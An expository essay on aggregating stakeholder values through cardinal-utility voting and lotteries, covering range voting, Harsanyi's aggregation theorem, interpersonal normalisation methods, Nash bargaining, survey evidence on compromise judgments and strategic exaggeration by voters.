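# Combining conflicting stakeholder values by voting with cardinal utilities and lotteries

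## What is a vote over utilities, and where does chance come in?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. It goes back to an eighteenth-century dispute between the Chevalier de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over how to count ballots, and much of it still concerns elections in which voters mark a favourite or rank the candidates. In mechanism design, a younger, related field, researchers treat a voting rule as a game and ask how people will fill in their ballots once they know how the votes are counted.

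Several stakeholders disagree about what a decision-maker should aim at, such as which policy a ministry should adopt or which objective a machine should pursue. There are m options, and the decision-maker needs one specification to follow. In a vote over utilities, each stakeholder gives every option a number that measures how much they value it, and a rule turns the numbers into a result. The result is either a single option or a lottery, which gives each option a probability so that the probabilities add up to 1.

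### Where the numbers come from

A ranking records only order. A stakeholder who ranks A first, C second and B last might find C almost as good as A or hardly better than B, and her ranking would be the same. Any numbers in the right order represent that ranking equally well, so averaging them is pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two coin-toss gambles. The prizes in the first have ordinal utilities of 2 and 4, which average 3, and the prizes in the second have 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four prizes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

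Cardinal utilities record the size of the gaps between options as well as their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to measure these gaps with gambles. A stakeholder compares getting C for certain with a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. She chooses the lottery when p is close to 1 and C when p is close to 0, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 0.6, then C lies six tenths of the way from B to A. On a scale where B has utility 0 and A has utility 1, C has utility 0.6, which is also the expected utility of the lottery (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0).

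The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If we had given B a 1 and A a 5, C would have been 3.4, and the new numbers would describe the same person just as well. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The zero and the unit are conventions, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratios between the gaps are the same on every such scale.

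Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist exactly when a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: for any option between two others, some mixture of the better and the worse one is exactly as good to her.
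- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each is only the prize of a lottery that otherwise, and with the same probability, yields some C.

Independence has the most famous counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many now choose the chance of $2,500. The two problems differ only in a 66% chance of $2,400, which both options include in the first problem and neither includes in the second, so independence requires the same choice in both. A stakeholder who chooses as these people do has no cardinal utilities in the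 strict sense, and the numbers on her ballot are utilities only in a looser sense. The computer scientist Felix Brandt (2017) raises a more practical concern in *Rolling the Dice*. He writes that people are often unaware of their full preferences over lotteries, and that the utilities they do assign tend to rest on arbitrary choices.

### One hundred stakeholders

The choice of zero and unit is harmless when utilities describe one person, but it matters when several people's utilities are added up, since a voter who scores from 0 to 1,000 would outweigh one who scores from 0 to 1. The usual remedy is 0–1 scaling, which subtracts the value of each person's worst option from all their utilities, then divides by the difference between their best and worst, so that everyone's scores run from 0 to 1. Whether one person's full range is worth as much as another's is a separate, hard question. Filos-Ratsikas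 and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, adopt the scaling and concede that it is "arguably ad hoc". They add, reasonably, that an instruction to score candidates from 0 to 1 makes no sense until voters know what the two ends stand for.

From here on, welfare means the sum of the stakeholders' scaled utilities for an option. Range voting targets this sum directly. Each voter scores every option, and the option with the highest total wins. In *range voting*, Smith allows any top score, such as 9 or 99, and counts approval voting, in which the only scores are 0 and 1, as the crudest version.

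Now take 100 stakeholders, three options and the following utilities.

| Stakeholders | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Welfare** | **45** | **44.5** | **66** |

A gets 45 points from its own supporters and none from anyone else. B gets 40 from its supporters and 4.5 from the group of 15, for a total of 44.5. C gets 27 from A's supporters, 24 from B's and 15 from its own, for a total of 66. If everyone scores honestly, range voting selects C, a compromise that only 15 people rank first but nobody ranks last. Counting only first choices would elect A.

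The numbers do real work in this result. Lower the 0.6 to 0.1 for both large groups, and C drops to 23.5 points while A wins with 45. Yet every ranking is the same as before. An ordinal rule, which uses only the rankings on the ballots, has to give the same answer in both cases, and so it must miss the best option in at least one of them. (C stays ahead as long as the two large groups value it above roughly 0.35.)

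All of this assumes that voters report their utilities honestly. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their own expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report. With two options, each voter's scaled utilities are 1 for one option and 0 for the other, so the totals are the numbers of supporters. A majority vote is then both strategyproof and best for welfare, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out. With three or more options, a voter can raise or lower their score for a middling option without changing their score for their favourite, and range voting is no longer strategyproof.

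Economists also ask whether a result is efficient, and with lotteries they can ask this after the draw (ex post) or before it (ex ante). A rule is ex post efficient if it never selects an option when another is better for everyone. A lottery is ex ante efficient if no other lottery gives everyone at least as much expected utility and someone more.

A lottery can be efficient ex post but not ex ante. A, B and C are each somebody's favourite, so whichever of them a draw produces, no other option is better for everyone. But in a coin toss between A and B, the 45 and the 40 each expect 0.5, and the 15 expect 0.15. C for certain gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 1, so all 100 people prefer it to the coin toss. Aziz (2020), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation*, warns more generally that randomising over options that are each efficient can lose efficiency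 ex ante. This is not rare. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) cites a result by Manea on allocating houses to people, in which the share of preference profiles where the two kinds of efficiency coincide shrinks to zero as the numbers of people and houses grow.

Rankings alone don't show whether the two large groups prefer C for certain to the coin toss. They prefer C if they value it at 0.6, but would prefer the toss if they valued C at 0.4. Allan Gibbard therefore proposed a stricter test in 1977 for ballots that hold only rankings. A lottery passes if it is ex ante efficient under every set of utilities that fits the rankings. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) takes up this test. The coin toss fails because it is inefficient when the large groups value C at 0.6, which fits their rankings. C for certain passes because any other lottery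 would leave the 15, who rank C first, worse off under any utilities that fit the rankings.

### Why a sum never needs a lottery

Suppose the decision-maker wants the highest expected welfare and may use any lottery, with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C). Each stakeholder's expected utility is the average of their three scores, weighted by those probabilities. Add this up over all 100 people and collect the terms for each option:

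expected welfare = 45 × p(A) + 44.5 × p(B) + 66 × p(C)

The expression is linear in the probabilities. It is a weighted average of the three totals, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. An equal chance for all three options yields about 51.8, and a coin toss between A and B yields 44.75. Each percentage point of probability moved from C to A lowers the result by 0.21. Only choosing C for certain reaches the maximum of 66. If two options had tied for the highest total, a lottery between them would only have matched that total. The same reasoning applies whatever the utilities are, and even if some stakeholders count for more than others.

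Brandt gives a smaller example with two options and three voters, two of whom prefer option a. Majority rule satisfies two of the three voters. A lottery that gives each option a probability in proportion to its support satisfies those two with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3, an average of 5/9. The argument also explains why Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen compare the expected welfare of lottery rules with the welfare of the best single option, since no lottery can exceed it.

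So a group has reason to use a lottery only if it doesn't fully trust its ballots or cares about something besides the sum of utilities.

### Reasons to use chance anyway

One reason to use chance is to encourage honest voting. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more options that can each win, the only rules without chance that are strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by lying, are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. If the rule instead draws one ballot at random and chooses that voter's favourite, it is still strategyproof, but no voter is fixed in advance as the dictator. A group might therefore accept a lottery to get honest ballots, and the linearity argument doesn't count against this because it assumed that ballots were already honest. Aziz adds a related motive, which is to give people a reason to vote at all. In the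 example, C leads by 21 points, so no single ballot can change the range-voting result, whereas under the random draw each ballot is worth one percentage point of its favourite's chance of winning.

Ties show most clearly why fairness between stakeholders can require chance. If two people want opposite things, any rule without chance must favour one of the people or one of the options. Brandt observes that even supposedly deterministic rules usually break such ties by drawing lots.

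John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a rational and impartial society must maximise a sum of its members' utilities. The economist Peter Diamond used a case of this sort to object in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) restates his example for two people and two policies. Society can choose policy 1 for certain or toss a fair coin to choose between the policies. The equally weighted sum of utilities is the same for both options, but Diamond held that basic fairness favours the coin toss.

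If he is right, society violates independence. Under independence, any mixture of two equally good policies is exactly as good as either one, so tossing the coin cannot be better. Harsanyi answered in 1975 that people who act on behalf of others should meet "higher standards of rationality" than they do in their own affairs. Amartya Sen did not accept that a higher standard had to include independence. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), which recounts the exchange, criticizes Harsanyi for a different reason. Under his condition, a society cannot be more cautious about risk than its members are, although someone who acts for others might well be more careful.

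The dispute is still open. Diamond's case is the easiest one for supporters of lotteries, because flipping a coin between tied options loses no welfare. Without a tie, giving the lower-scoring option a chance reduces expected welfare. Suppose C drops out of the example. The 15 now have B as their best remaining option, so 0–1 scaling raises their score for B to 1, and B beats A by 55 to 45. If the same split recurs every year, the 45 always lose. A lottery with 55% on B and 45% on A would give them a share of the wins, but it would lower expected welfare from 55 to 50.5. It would also choose A, which a majority opposes, 45% of the time, and Brandt warns that such results can meet strong resistance. The utilities do not determine how much welfare to give up for a fairer chance, so someone has to decide that.

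A group may also choose to maximise something other than the sum of utilities. The Nash lottery, for instance, maximises the product of the stakeholders' expected utilities. With two people who want opposite things, a lottery that gives one of them probability p gives the other 1 − p. The product p(1 − p) is 0 at either sure option and peaks at 1/4 when p is one half. In the contest between 55 and 45, the product is highest when B has a 55% chance and A has 45%. The product is not linear in the probabilities, so maximising it can require a lottery even when all ballots are honest.

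### What a lottery can stand for

If a rule returns 60% for A and 40% for B, the decision-maker can apply that result in several ways. Aziz distinguishes a random draw, a division of time, and a frequency over many occasions of the same decision, and adds the division of a budget. The formulas are the same for all four, but the outcomes for stakeholders are very different.

The decision-maker can draw once and follow the result from then on, which yields a single, fixed specification. This procedure is fair only before the draw, because if B comes up, the supporters of A live under B for as long as the arrangement lasts. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, expect that many would see a lottery for the U.S. presidency as a failure of democracy, although ancient Athens chose officials by lot and considered this democratic. They also note that cautious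 voters may prefer a sure result when the decision will not be repeated. But if stakeholders' utilities come from choices between gambles, those utilities already reflect that caution.

If each decision gets a fresh draw, luck evens out over many decisions. Brandl and colleagues have in mind coworkers who pick a place for lunch every day, or an internet radio station that picks the next song from its listeners' stored preferences. The vote still produces a single lottery, but the decision-maker draws from it repeatedly, choosing A on some occasions and B on others. Nobody minds this for lunch, but a hospital that drew its priority rule afresh for every patient would treat two people in the same condition differently, and many stakeholders would count that as a fault in itself.

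Dividing time between A and B is also a rotation, but a calendar rather than chance determines that A applies for six months in every ten and B for the other four. Dividing a budget is not a rotation, because if A and B are projects, the decision-maker can fund both at once, 60 to 40. That split is one standing plan and therefore one specification. This works only when the options can be divided, and mutually exclusive policies cannot be.

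Shares of time and money raise one more difficulty, which is easy to miss because the formula is the same as for lotteries. The stakeholder who values C at 0.6 has shown that she would trade it for a 60% chance of A with B otherwise. Her answers about gambles do not show whether she would trade it for six years of A followed by four of B, so anyone running a vote that divides time or money has to ask her directly.

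## Can different people's utilities be put on one scale?

Range voting selected C in the example because we gave everyone's full range, from worst option to best, the same weight, which nothing on the ballots required. If each of the 45 supporters of A counted three times, A would beat C by 135 points to 120. If each of the 40 supporters of B counted three times instead, B would beat C by 124.5 to 114. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method does not determine which weighting is right, because it measures each person's utilities separately.

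### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities at all comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He proved that under three conditions a society must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, uses these:

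- Each person's preferences between lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- Society's preferences between lotteries meet them too.
- If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers it, society strictly prefers it as well. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

Society's utility W for an option x then has the form

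W(x) = w₁ × u₁(x) + w₂ × u₂(x) + … + wₙ × uₙ(x) + a constant

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utilities and all the weights w can be positive.

The proof represents each lottery by the list of expected utilities it gives people. If we treat the three groups in the example as three people, A is the list (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0.3), and a coin toss between them is (0.5, 0.5, 0.15). If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too, and W therefore depends only on the list. The coin toss's list is halfway between those of A and B. Because society also follows expected utility, its value for the coin toss is halfway between its values for A and B. In general, W turns any mixture of lists into the same mixture of values. A function with this property is linear apart from a constant, so W is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant.

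Harsanyi assumed only that society is indifferent whenever everyone is, which does not rule out negative weights. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post on how a machine should combine all of humanity's preferences, derives this assumption from another one, that society follows every unanimous strict preference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between X and Y but society prefers Y, and suppose everyone prefers some option G to another option H. If X is mixed with a small chance of G, and Y with the same chance of H, everyone prefers the first mixture, so society must too. But if the chance is small enough, society still prefers the second because it prefers Y to X, which is a contradiction.

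Anyone who rejects the weighted sum has to reject one of the conditions. Suppose three policies give two people utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). A society that judges each outcome by its worse-off member values the policies at 0, 0 and 0.4. If it also follows expected utility, it values a coin toss between the first two at 0 and chooses the third. But both people prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. The forum post uses this kind of result to argue against adding a term for equality to the sum. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. The toss always leaves one person with 1 and the other with 0, and the two agree to it only because neither knows who will lose.

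### What the sum measures

Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, accepted the mathematics but denied that Harsanyi's sum measures a group's total well-being. The 0.6 that A's supporters give C comes from their choices between gambles. Their well-being under C might be only 0.36 of the way from its level under B to its level under A, and they might rate C higher because they dislike risk. If everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, total well-being is 45.6 under C and 45 under A, while total utility is 66 under C and 45 under A. In that case, a society that added utilities would be adding square roots of well-being, which gives extra weight to gains for the badly off, whereas classical utilitarians wanted to add well-being itself.

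Harsanyi replied that Sen would have society choose by the same sum but refuse to call its terms welfare, which he compared to a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right anyway. In her view, nobody before decision theory had settled what it means for one gain in well-being to be twice another. Harsanyi offered a meaning and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that meaning, so she regards the quarrel as one about words. Sen held that we can judge the size of such gains by introspection, without gambles. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers another defence of Harsanyi, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark grants that they point to a feature of expected utility that he and Sen had ignored, but he is not persuaded that it rescues the argument.

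A group can vote with utilities without settling this question, as long as nobody defends the winner as the option that makes people's lives go best overall. It still needs weights, though, and Greaves concedes that Harsanyi's theorem does not supply them. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten and divide their weight by ten, W stays the same, so all three winners at the start of this section fit the theorem. Börgers and Choo (2017) show in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that this freedom would let a planner nearly ignore someone whose taste he considers bad, or give extra weight to someone who disagrees with everyone else to protect a minority.

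Harsanyi's second argument concerns what a person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Everyone then gets equal weight, but she must already be able to compare being one person under A with being another person under B. Harsanyi assumed that all such choosers would make the same comparisons, and *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that many have disputed this.

### Three ways to set the unit

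One could look for a real common unit. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparisons between people with the help of an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. An ordinary ballot does not collect that information. The alternative is to compute a unit from each person's own scores, for which the main candidates are:

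- **0–1 scaling:** (utility − worst) / (best − worst)
- **Equal variance:** (utility − mean) / standard deviation
- **Equal sums:** (utility − worst) / (the total of utility − worst over all options)

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that people can mean different things by a formula that puts utilities on one scale. They may think that utilities really do compare in this way, or that it is fair to treat them as if they did. They may also think that there is no fact about how utilities compare, and that people just need a common scale to reach an agreement. This last view is one way to understand range voting.

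The case for 0–1 scaling rests on a theorem. Kenneth Arrow had shown that no rule for combining rankings, apart from dictatorship, meets a short list of mild-looking conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that society's ranking of B and C may depend only on how people rank B against C. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened the conditions, chiefly by allowing the strength of preferences to count, and proved that the only rule that meets the weakened conditions is to scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them. They argue that Arrow's independence condition must be dropped anyway, because the only evidence that one person prefers B to C more strongly than another does is how each of them compares B and C with other options.

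Börgers and Choo reach the same rule by a simpler route. They ask how much of one person's chance of getting their best option rather than their worst a planner would give up to raise another person's chance by one percentage point. They then impose three conditions on this exchange rate:

- It depends only on the preferences of the two people concerned, which rules out the bonus for minorities.
- It stays the same when people change their minds only about options that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the rest.
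- It treats everyone alike.

The rate must then always be one for one, which is 0–1 scaling. The second condition rules out the other two formulas, because a middling option's score affects both the variance and the sum. But the proof requires at least three people, more than six times as many options as people, and no two people with identical preferences. It doesn't cover our 100 stakeholders, who have only three options and fall into three blocs of identical voters. Börgers and Choo also present their conditions as a description of how a planner might choose, without arguing that planners should choose that way.

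Sen proposed equal sums in 1970 to show that 0–1 scaling is not the only method that seems fair. Everyone gets the same number of points to distribute among the options. With ten options and one point each, a person who likes only one option can give it the full point, while a person who likes only the other nine can give each just 1/9. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the formula because it treats these opposite preferences unequally. Adding duplicate options can also change the result under equal sums, but not under 0–1 scaling. With thirteen extra copies of A in the original example, A's supporters use up nearly all their points on the copies, and B overtakes C by 28.46 to 28.39.

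Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour equal variance because they want everyone to have an equal say. They mainly discuss people who are unsure which moral theory is right, such as Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. The ban sorts all acts into two classes, so under 0–1 scaling every lie is as bad as utilitarianism's worst imaginable catastrophe. Sophie then must not lie, even to a murderer at her door. Voters can differ in the same way. Suppose that, of ten options, one voter considers five perfect and five terrible, while another has a single favourite, a single worst option and eight in the middle at 0.5. Under 0–1 scaling, the first voter's utilities differ by a full point in 25 of the 45 possible pairs of options, and the second voter's in only one. Equal variance scales up the second voter's utilities by a factor of about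 2.2 relative to the first's.

They support this with a geometric argument. If each option is an axis, a person's utilities are a point in space. People who are indifferent between all the options lie on a line and have no influence on the result, so distance from that line can measure how much say someone has. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say means equal variance. But if distance means the largest difference along any one axis, equal say means 0–1 scaling. A second argument, about how much a person can expect to gain from a little extra voting weight, also favours variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. In the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, one of their collaborators writes that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because no formula was clearly best.

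### Adding an option that nobody chooses

In the original example, C wins under all three formulas, so the choice of formula hardly matters. Now suppose somebody adds option D. The 45 supporters of A dislike D far more than they dislike B, and everyone else scores D at 0, the same as A. D is now the worst option for the 45, so they rescale their scores to 1 for A, 0.96 for C, 0.9 for B and 0 for D. The table counts everyone's worst option as 0 under each formula, so totals are comparable only within a row and column.

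| Scaling | A, B and C | With D added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A 45, B 44.5, **C 66** | A 45, **B 85**, C 82.2, D 0 |
| Equal variance | A 109.5, B 108.1, **C 159.9** | A 108.6, **B 203.0**, C 197.6, D 0 |
| Equal sums | A 28.1, B 28.5, **C 43.4** | A 15.7, **B 42.6**, C 41.6, D 0 |

The winner changes from C to B, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Under 0–1 scaling, the 45 used to rate C 0.6 points above B, which gave C an advantage of 27 points. After the rescaling, the gap is only 0.06 points each, or 2.7 in total. The other 55 people favour B over C by 5.5 points on balance, which is more than 2.7, so B wins. On the old scale, the 45 would rate D at −9, but −4 would have been low enough to make B the winner.

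So whoever writes the list has power over the result even when every ballot is honest. A supporter of B can exploit the rescaling by proposing an option that would be dreadful for A's supporters and that everyone else is indifferent to. The obvious safeguard is to remove, before scoring, any option that everyone considers worse than the same alternative. This would remove D, since all 100 people prefer B to it, but D would stay on the list if even one stakeholder sincerely liked it best.

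A group can also fix the ends of the scale in advance. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the scaling in terms of a "good" and a "bad" option, which are usually the best and the worst but need not be. If the 45 keep A at 1 and B at 0, each of them gives D −9, and C still wins with 66 points. But the 45 then have far more influence whenever D is a serious contender. Even if the other 55 people all gave D a full point, its total would be −350. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it right that a decision can matter more to some people than to others, and recommend scaling over all the options that might ever come up, though they admit this is much harder in practice.

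Any formula that rescales utilities afresh for each list of options can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For example, 0–1 scaling amounts to majority voting when there are only two options, and Condorcet knew that majority voting can produce cycles. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no scaling that respects unanimous preferences, except dictatorship, is independent of irrelevant alternatives. None except dictatorship is immune to lying either, and lying is a problem even on a fixed scale.

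### Nash's product

The mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems needs no common unit. It selects the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

where d is the utility each person would get from a fallback, usually whatever happens if they fail to agree. Only options that leave nobody below their fallback qualify. If we measure one person's utility in units a tenth the size, every product becomes ten times larger and the winner is the same. Moving that person's zero changes u and d equally, so the difference between them does not change.

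The result now depends on the fallback instead of the unit. If D is the fallback in the example, C's product is 1.7 times B's and C wins. If failure to agree would be even worse for the 45, so that it is more than about 11 times as far below B as A is above B, B wins. People with a lot to lose from a breakdown get a worse deal, as they often do in real negotiations. Adding an option no longer changes how B compares with C unless it changes the fallback, so whoever decides what happens without an agreement now has the power that the list's author had. Arrow's condition still fails, because the fallback is a third option that affects the comparison.

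A product is not a weighted sum, so Nash's rule must break one of Harsanyi's conditions. A commenter on the forum post about Harsanyi's theorem gives an example in which one agent wants a universe of paperclips, another wants staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. Paperclips for certain would give the second agent a utility of 0, less than the 0.3 it expects from fighting, and staples for certain would do the same to the first. A coin toss between the two gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5. A group that accepts the coin toss but rejects both of its possible outcomes violates independence, as Diamond's society does.

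### Which compromises people judge best

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer to maximize the sum or the product of the groups' benefits. They asked American adults to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, and to pick the "best compromise". Each proposal would benefit three equally large groups, for example through shorter waits, cheaper visits or more years of life. In one scenario, one proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 to 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

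When the product and the sum favoured different proposals, participants mostly chose the one favoured by the product. Each of four conditions had 102 participants and produced 216 responses to such scenarios. Without charts, 116 responses (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum, whereas random guessing would have given each a third. In the three conditions with charts, between 145 and 165 responses matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. Even participants who saw only a chart whose areas represented the sum preferred the product. The result without charts is less reliable than it looks, because when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses (42%) chose it.

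Participants also preferred the product's choice to that of a rule that maximises the smallest benefit, which counts against the simpler explanation that people dislike leaving a group with almost nothing. When Moore and colleagues subtracted a penalty for inequality from the sum, participants still preferred the product wherever the two rules disagreed, whatever the size of the penalty. However, the participants were outsiders with nothing at stake, and a stakeholder who has just lost a vote might view the product differently. All the groups' benefits were also in the same unit, either dollars or days, so the experiment did not address the problem of finding a common unit.

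A 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did when the rules disagreed. In the matching scenarios where the rules agreed, it did better than random guessing only when its instructions described how to calculate the product.

The two rules often give the same result. They gave different results in 17% of scenarios with random benefits between 1 and 101, but in only 0.8% of those that used just the values 1, 51 and 101. In data from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, Moore and colleagues found different results in 89 of 12,600 cases.

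## What happens when stakeholders exaggerate?

C wins the original example with 66 points because the 45 supporters of A honestly score C at 0.6. If they score it at 0 instead and everyone else stays honest, the totals become 45 for A, 44.5 for B and 39 for C. A's supporters then get their favourite by pretending that C is as bad as B.

If the 40 supporters of B expect this, they can raise C from 0.6 to 1, which gives C 55 points and makes it the winner again. The 15 who rank C first can also stop A by raising B from 0.3 to 0.34, which gives B 45.1 points. But each group would rather the other exaggerate, because the 40 prefer B and the 15 prefer C. If neither group does, A wins. The result therefore depends on who exaggerates and on what they expect everyone else to do.

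### The best ballot under range voting

A ballot matters to the result only if it is pivotal, meaning that a change to it would change the winner. In a large group, this almost always requires two options to be nearly tied for first place. Let p(AC) measure how likely A and C are to be in such a close race, and let s(A), s(B) and s(C) be the scores on one voter's ballot. The chance that her ballot makes A win instead of C is then roughly p(AC) × [s(A) − s(C)], because a gap of one point covers twice as many possible margins as a gap of half a point. If we multiply this by how much more she values A than C, and do the same for the other pairs, we get

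expected gain = p(AB) × [s(A) − s(B)] × [u(A) − u(B)]
+ p(AC) × [s(A) − s(C)] × [u(A) − u(C)]
+ p(BC) × [s(B) − s(C)] × [u(B) − u(C)]

A supporter of A has utilities of 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.6 for C. The terms that contain her score for C add up to

s(C) × [0.6 × p(BC) − 0.4 × p(AC)]

The term in brackets doesn't depend on s(C), so her expected gain is linear in that score. She should give C a 1 if the term is positive and a 0 if it is negative. Her honest 0.6 is as good as either extreme only when the term is exactly zero. By the same reasoning, she should give A a 1 and B a 0, whatever she expects. Her best ballot therefore contains only zeros and ones, which turns range voting into approval voting.

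The 0.6 now serves as a threshold, because the bracket is positive when fewer than 60% of C's close races are against A. So she approves C if she mostly fears B, and scores it at 0 if she thinks A could win.

Supporters of B likewise approve C if fewer than 60% of its close races are against B. If everyone has the same expectations, the shares of C's close races against A and against B add up to 100%, so at most one of the large groups scores C at 0, and C gets at least 55 points. The compromise is in danger when expectations differ. If A's supporters expect a close race between A and C while B's supporters expect one between B and C, both groups score C at 0 and C gets only 15 points.

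### Large and small electorates

Núñez and Laslier, in *Preference Intensity Representation*, ask whether a finer scale is of any use once voters think like this. They work with a model of large elections that Roger Myerson and Robert Weber introduced in 1993, which assumes that:

- The rule adds up points, and there is a limit on how many points a voter can give an option.
- Voters maximise their expected utility, and all of them have the same estimate of how likely each pair of options is to tie for first place.
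- A single ballot is too small to affect those estimates.
- Options with higher expected totals are far more likely to be in a tie for first place, and ties between three options are too rare to matter.

Núñez and Laslier call a ballot extremal if it favours some options over others and no mixture of other ballots can reproduce it. The honest ballot of A's supporters (1 for A, 0 for B, 0.6 for C) is not extremal because it is a mixture of 60% approving A and C and 40% approving only A. If 27 of the 45 supporters approved both options and the other 18 approved only A, C would get 27 points from them, the same as from honest ballots. They prove that any equilibrium with non-extremal ballots has an equivalent one in which everybody casts extremal ballots. Two rules with the same extremal ballots, up to a change of unit, therefore have equivalent equilibria. This makes range voting on any finite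 scale, whether 0 to 2 or 0 to 100, strategically equivalent to approval voting. It also makes cumulative voting, which gives people a fixed number of points to spread over the options, equivalent to naming a single option.

In this model, an equilibrium requires each ballot to be a best reply to the expected order of finish, and the totals to produce that order. Suppose everyone in the example expects C to finish first, A second and B third. The 45 score C at 0 to help A beat it, and the 40 score C at 1 to stop A. The 15 score B at 0 because points for B could only hurt C. The totals are A 45, B 40 and C 55, which match the expected order. If everyone expected any of the other five orders, the totals would not match it.

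Exaggeration therefore does not hurt C here, but unfortunately C would also win if the two large groups barely valued it. Suppose both value C at only 0.1. Honest range voting then elects A, but the ballots in the last paragraph are still best replies because the 40 still slightly prefer C to A, so C again wins with 55 points. When voters are this sure of the order of finish, their best ballots depend only on their rankings, and range voting makes the same mistake as an ordinal rule. If they are less sure, the thresholds matter again. At a value of 0.1, supporters of B approve C only if they think that fewer than 10% of C's close races are against B.

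Núñez and Laslier acknowledge that there is little evidence on how people vote under these rules. In the few experiments they cite, the same candidate tended to win under approval voting and under finer scales, but voters didn't give mostly the highest and lowest scores. Many people apparently score options more honestly than the model predicts. This makes the totals more accurate, but it also lets voters who exaggerate take advantage of honest ones.

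The result also fails for small electorates, and many stakeholder votes are small. Núñez and Laslier construct an election with seven voters, three options (X, Y and Z) and scores of 0, 1 or 2. Two of the voters value X at 0, Y at 6 and Z at 1, and they give X nothing and Y two points. Given how the other voters behave, if one of the two gives Z nothing, X wins two times in three. If she gives Z two points, Z wins outright, and if she gives it one point, there is a tie. When a fair draw breaks ties, the middle score is worth about 1.11 to her and either extreme is worth 1. In a group this small, one ballot can change which options are in contention, so her expected gain is no longer linear in the score she gives. She still chooses the middle score strategically, and it need not match how much she values Z.

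### Why scores do not escape Gibbard's theorem

Changing how the scores are added up would not remove the problem. In 1973, Gibbard studied procedures that use people's ballots to pick one outcome without using chance, whether the ballots are rankings, scores or anything else. He proved that if at least three outcomes are possible and no single person can force whichever of them she wants, then someone can have preferences for which no ballot is best regardless of how the others vote. The supporter of A is in this position under range voting, because her best score for C depends on the other votes, which she has to guess. She should score C at 0 if A and C are level and B is far behind, but at 1 if B and C are level and A is far behind.

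The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is stated for rankings, but its limits extend to deterministic rules that use scores, even though scores contain more information. Suppose two voters both rank A first, C second and B last, but the first values C at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. Suppose also that, with everyone else's ballots fixed, the first voter's honest scores would make C win and the second's would make A win. Both voters prefer A to C, so the first would gain by copying the second's ballot. Whenever their ballots would lead to different winners, one of them would gain by copying the other, because they agree on which winner is better. A deterministic rule is therefore strategyproof only if ballots with the same ranking always lead to the same winner. Such a rule uses only the rankings, so the theorem applies to it.

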